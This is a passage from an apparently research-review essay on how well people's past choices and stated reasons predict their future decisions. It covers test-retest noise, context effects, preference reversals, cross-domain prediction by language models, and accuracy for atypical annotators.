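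The interval between repeats can help separate random slips from changes of mind. Slips should be as common after an hour as after a month, while changes of mind should accumulate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models fitted to separate sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests some real change even within two weeks.

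Predictions were least accurate for the 153 people whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups, because they sorted people by inconsistency, and inconsistent people are by definition harder to predict. Better evidence of change is that a model trained on one session became less accurate for this group as they answered more questions, clearly so for three of the four training sessions.

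Boerstler and colleagues also claimed that the way people decide changed between sessions. Models trained on different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible cases, compared with 89% for an artificial person who followed a fixed rule. But the artificial person never made random slips, so slips by real people could have produced some or all of the difference. A fairer comparison would use an artificial person who follows a fixed rule but slips as often as real people do.

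The evidence of change is better over longer periods. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of willingness to take risks from more than 579,000 respondents. Their statistical model separates measurement error from change over time. They estimate that 61% of the differences between people's self-descriptions are real rather than error, compared with 25% for tasks in which people choose between gambles. Agreement between repeated measurements fell over the years, more steeply for self-descriptions than for tasks.

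Self-descriptions were more reliable than choices, which supports using people's words. However, different measures of risk preference agreed poorly with one another, so even a reliable self-description may predict a particular choice poorly.

A stated reason might help distinguish a change of mind from a slip. If a traveler says "I have a baby now, so no more night flights", an assistant has reason to give her older bookings less weight. But the choice blindness experiments showed that a fluent reason alone is weak evidence. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices cannot reveal why someone changed and that researchers need to collect people's reasoning too. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe their strategies, but they compared these descriptions with the fitted weights and did not use them to predict choices. The most stable participants' importance scores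 matched their fitted weights worst, probably because these participants named more features than they used.

### When the options or the question change

A person's preferences can also depend on the other options she has seen. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, discuss experiments in which people accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of a gain or a loss. Some people saw gains of up to £20 and others saw gains of up to £40, and the range of losses varied in the same way. These groups differed greatly in how often they accepted identical gambles. The researchers explain that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen recently, so a £10 gain seems large among gains of up to £20 and small among gains of up to £40. Similarly, a $370 fare may look cheap to a traveller who has just been offered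 several at $700.

Weights fitted to one set of a person's choices can fail to predict another set, even when the options are of the same kind. Walasek and colleagues randomly split a large set of risky choices in half and used each half to estimate how much more each person minded losses than valued equal gains. A person's rank in one half did not predict their rank in the other, and random answering explained only part of this. Predictions can still be good when the weights are unstable, because different weights can produce similar predictions. But if an assistant tells the traveller "you care three times as much about price as about time", that ratio may apply only to the flights she happened to see.

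In the logistic choice model, adding a third flight never changes how often people pick the first relative to the second. But people show an *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added, and a *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one. Peng and colleagues tested their digital twins for both effects and found neither.

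People's preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose or to name a price. In *Preference Reversals*, people chose twice between the bets in each pair, one offering a likely small win and the other an unlikely large one. They took the small win both times in 66% of pairs and the large one both times in 13%. But when they priced each bet, they put a higher price on the large win in 61% of pairs. *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* found a similar effect with delayed rewards. People chose the smaller, sooner reward 74% of the time but bid more for it only 31% of the time. This complicates the earlier advice to ask the traveller what she would pay to save an hour, because her answer may not match the choice she makes from a list of flights.

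A note such as "it was the middle price" could show that the other options influenced her, but only if she noticed their influence, which the shoppers who chose between stockings did not. Reasons may also change with the options, as they did in the lottery experiment by Fuławka and colleagues. To test whether notes help when the options change, researchers could collect people's reasons for choices from one range of options and use them to predict choices from another.

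### From one domain to another

An assistant that has learned from a person's flight choices may have to book a hotel or decide whether to buy insurance. Park and colleagues tested how well people's words predict a different kind of decision. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a two-hour interview with each participant and the participant's survey answers. Its accuracy on new survey questions was 72.8%, compared with 60.4% when it had only demographic facts.

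Adding interviews and surveys did not improve predictions for five economic games played for real money, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Inconsistency does not explain these errors, because the players' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90. The model predicted more selfish and calculating behavior than people showed, regardless of the information it was given about them.

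Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture what people say they value without capturing how they act when money and reputation are at stake. But their experiment tests self-descriptions and life stories, and an explanation of an earlier decision to share money might have been more useful. The traveller's remark that she dreads changing planes could plausibly help an assistant plan a train journey. "It was cheap" is less certain to apply to other choices, since someone who saves on flights may do so to spend more on hotels.

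### Decisions without precedent

People make some decisions only once, such as whether to have a risky operation or move abroad for a job. The choice history then contains nothing similar, so the predictor has to rely on other people's choices or on general statements about what matters to the person. No one can measure her retest agreement either, because she can't make the decision again under the same conditions. The kidney experiments are only a partial substitute, since the participants were ordinary people with nothing at stake.

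In principle, a person's words have their greatest advantage over past choices here, because a reason such as "I'd rather have a short life at home than a long one in hospital" covers cases that no earlier choice resembles. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

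The surrogate studies described earlier come closest to testing high-stakes decisions. They found little clear benefit from hearing a patient's wishes, but the choices in these studies were hypothetical too.

### People who are unlike the rest

When a person's history is small, such as the eight choices between app screens, a prediction depends mostly on the population prior, so it is less accurate for people with unusual tastes.

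Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets in which annotators rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. They compared the errors for different annotators in the same dataset. The methods did worse on people who often disagreed with the others. For an annotator one standard deviation above average in disagreement, the squared error was 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no detectable difference.

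Frequent disagreement can come from unusual opinions or from careless answers, and Lowmanstone and colleagues could not separate the two. Asking the annotators to rate some texts again would help, because a careless annotator would also disagree with her own earlier ratings. The result about the number of ratings compares different people, so it does not show that extra ratings from the same person would be useless. The study did not prompt language models to make the predictions.

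Differences in accuracy between groups can have the same two causes. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues compared such gaps with differences in how consistently each group repeated its own answers. When the model had only demographic facts, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points, the same size as the gap in consistency. Gaps by education and income also shrank, to 2.7 and 2.6 points. Richer information about individuals can therefore reduce these gaps, although the study did not separately test the effect of knowing people's reasons for particular choices.

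The worked example suggests that stated reasons should help most in predicting the choices of unusual people. Suppose again that 70% of travellers care mainly about price, 10% mainly about duration and 20% about both. A new traveller takes a flight that is both cheaper and faster than the alternative, and the predicted chance that she will next choose a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one is 0.74. If her note explaining the choice is reliable and says "it was cheaper", as most people's would, the prediction rises to 0.83. If it says "it was faster", the prediction falls to 0.48, a change almost three times as large.

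The experiments that added annotators' explanations to their labels had only four annotators per dataset, too few to test this idea. Researchers could test it properly on the Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators. They could measure how much explanations improve predictions for each person and check whether the gain is larger for people who usually disagree with the majority.
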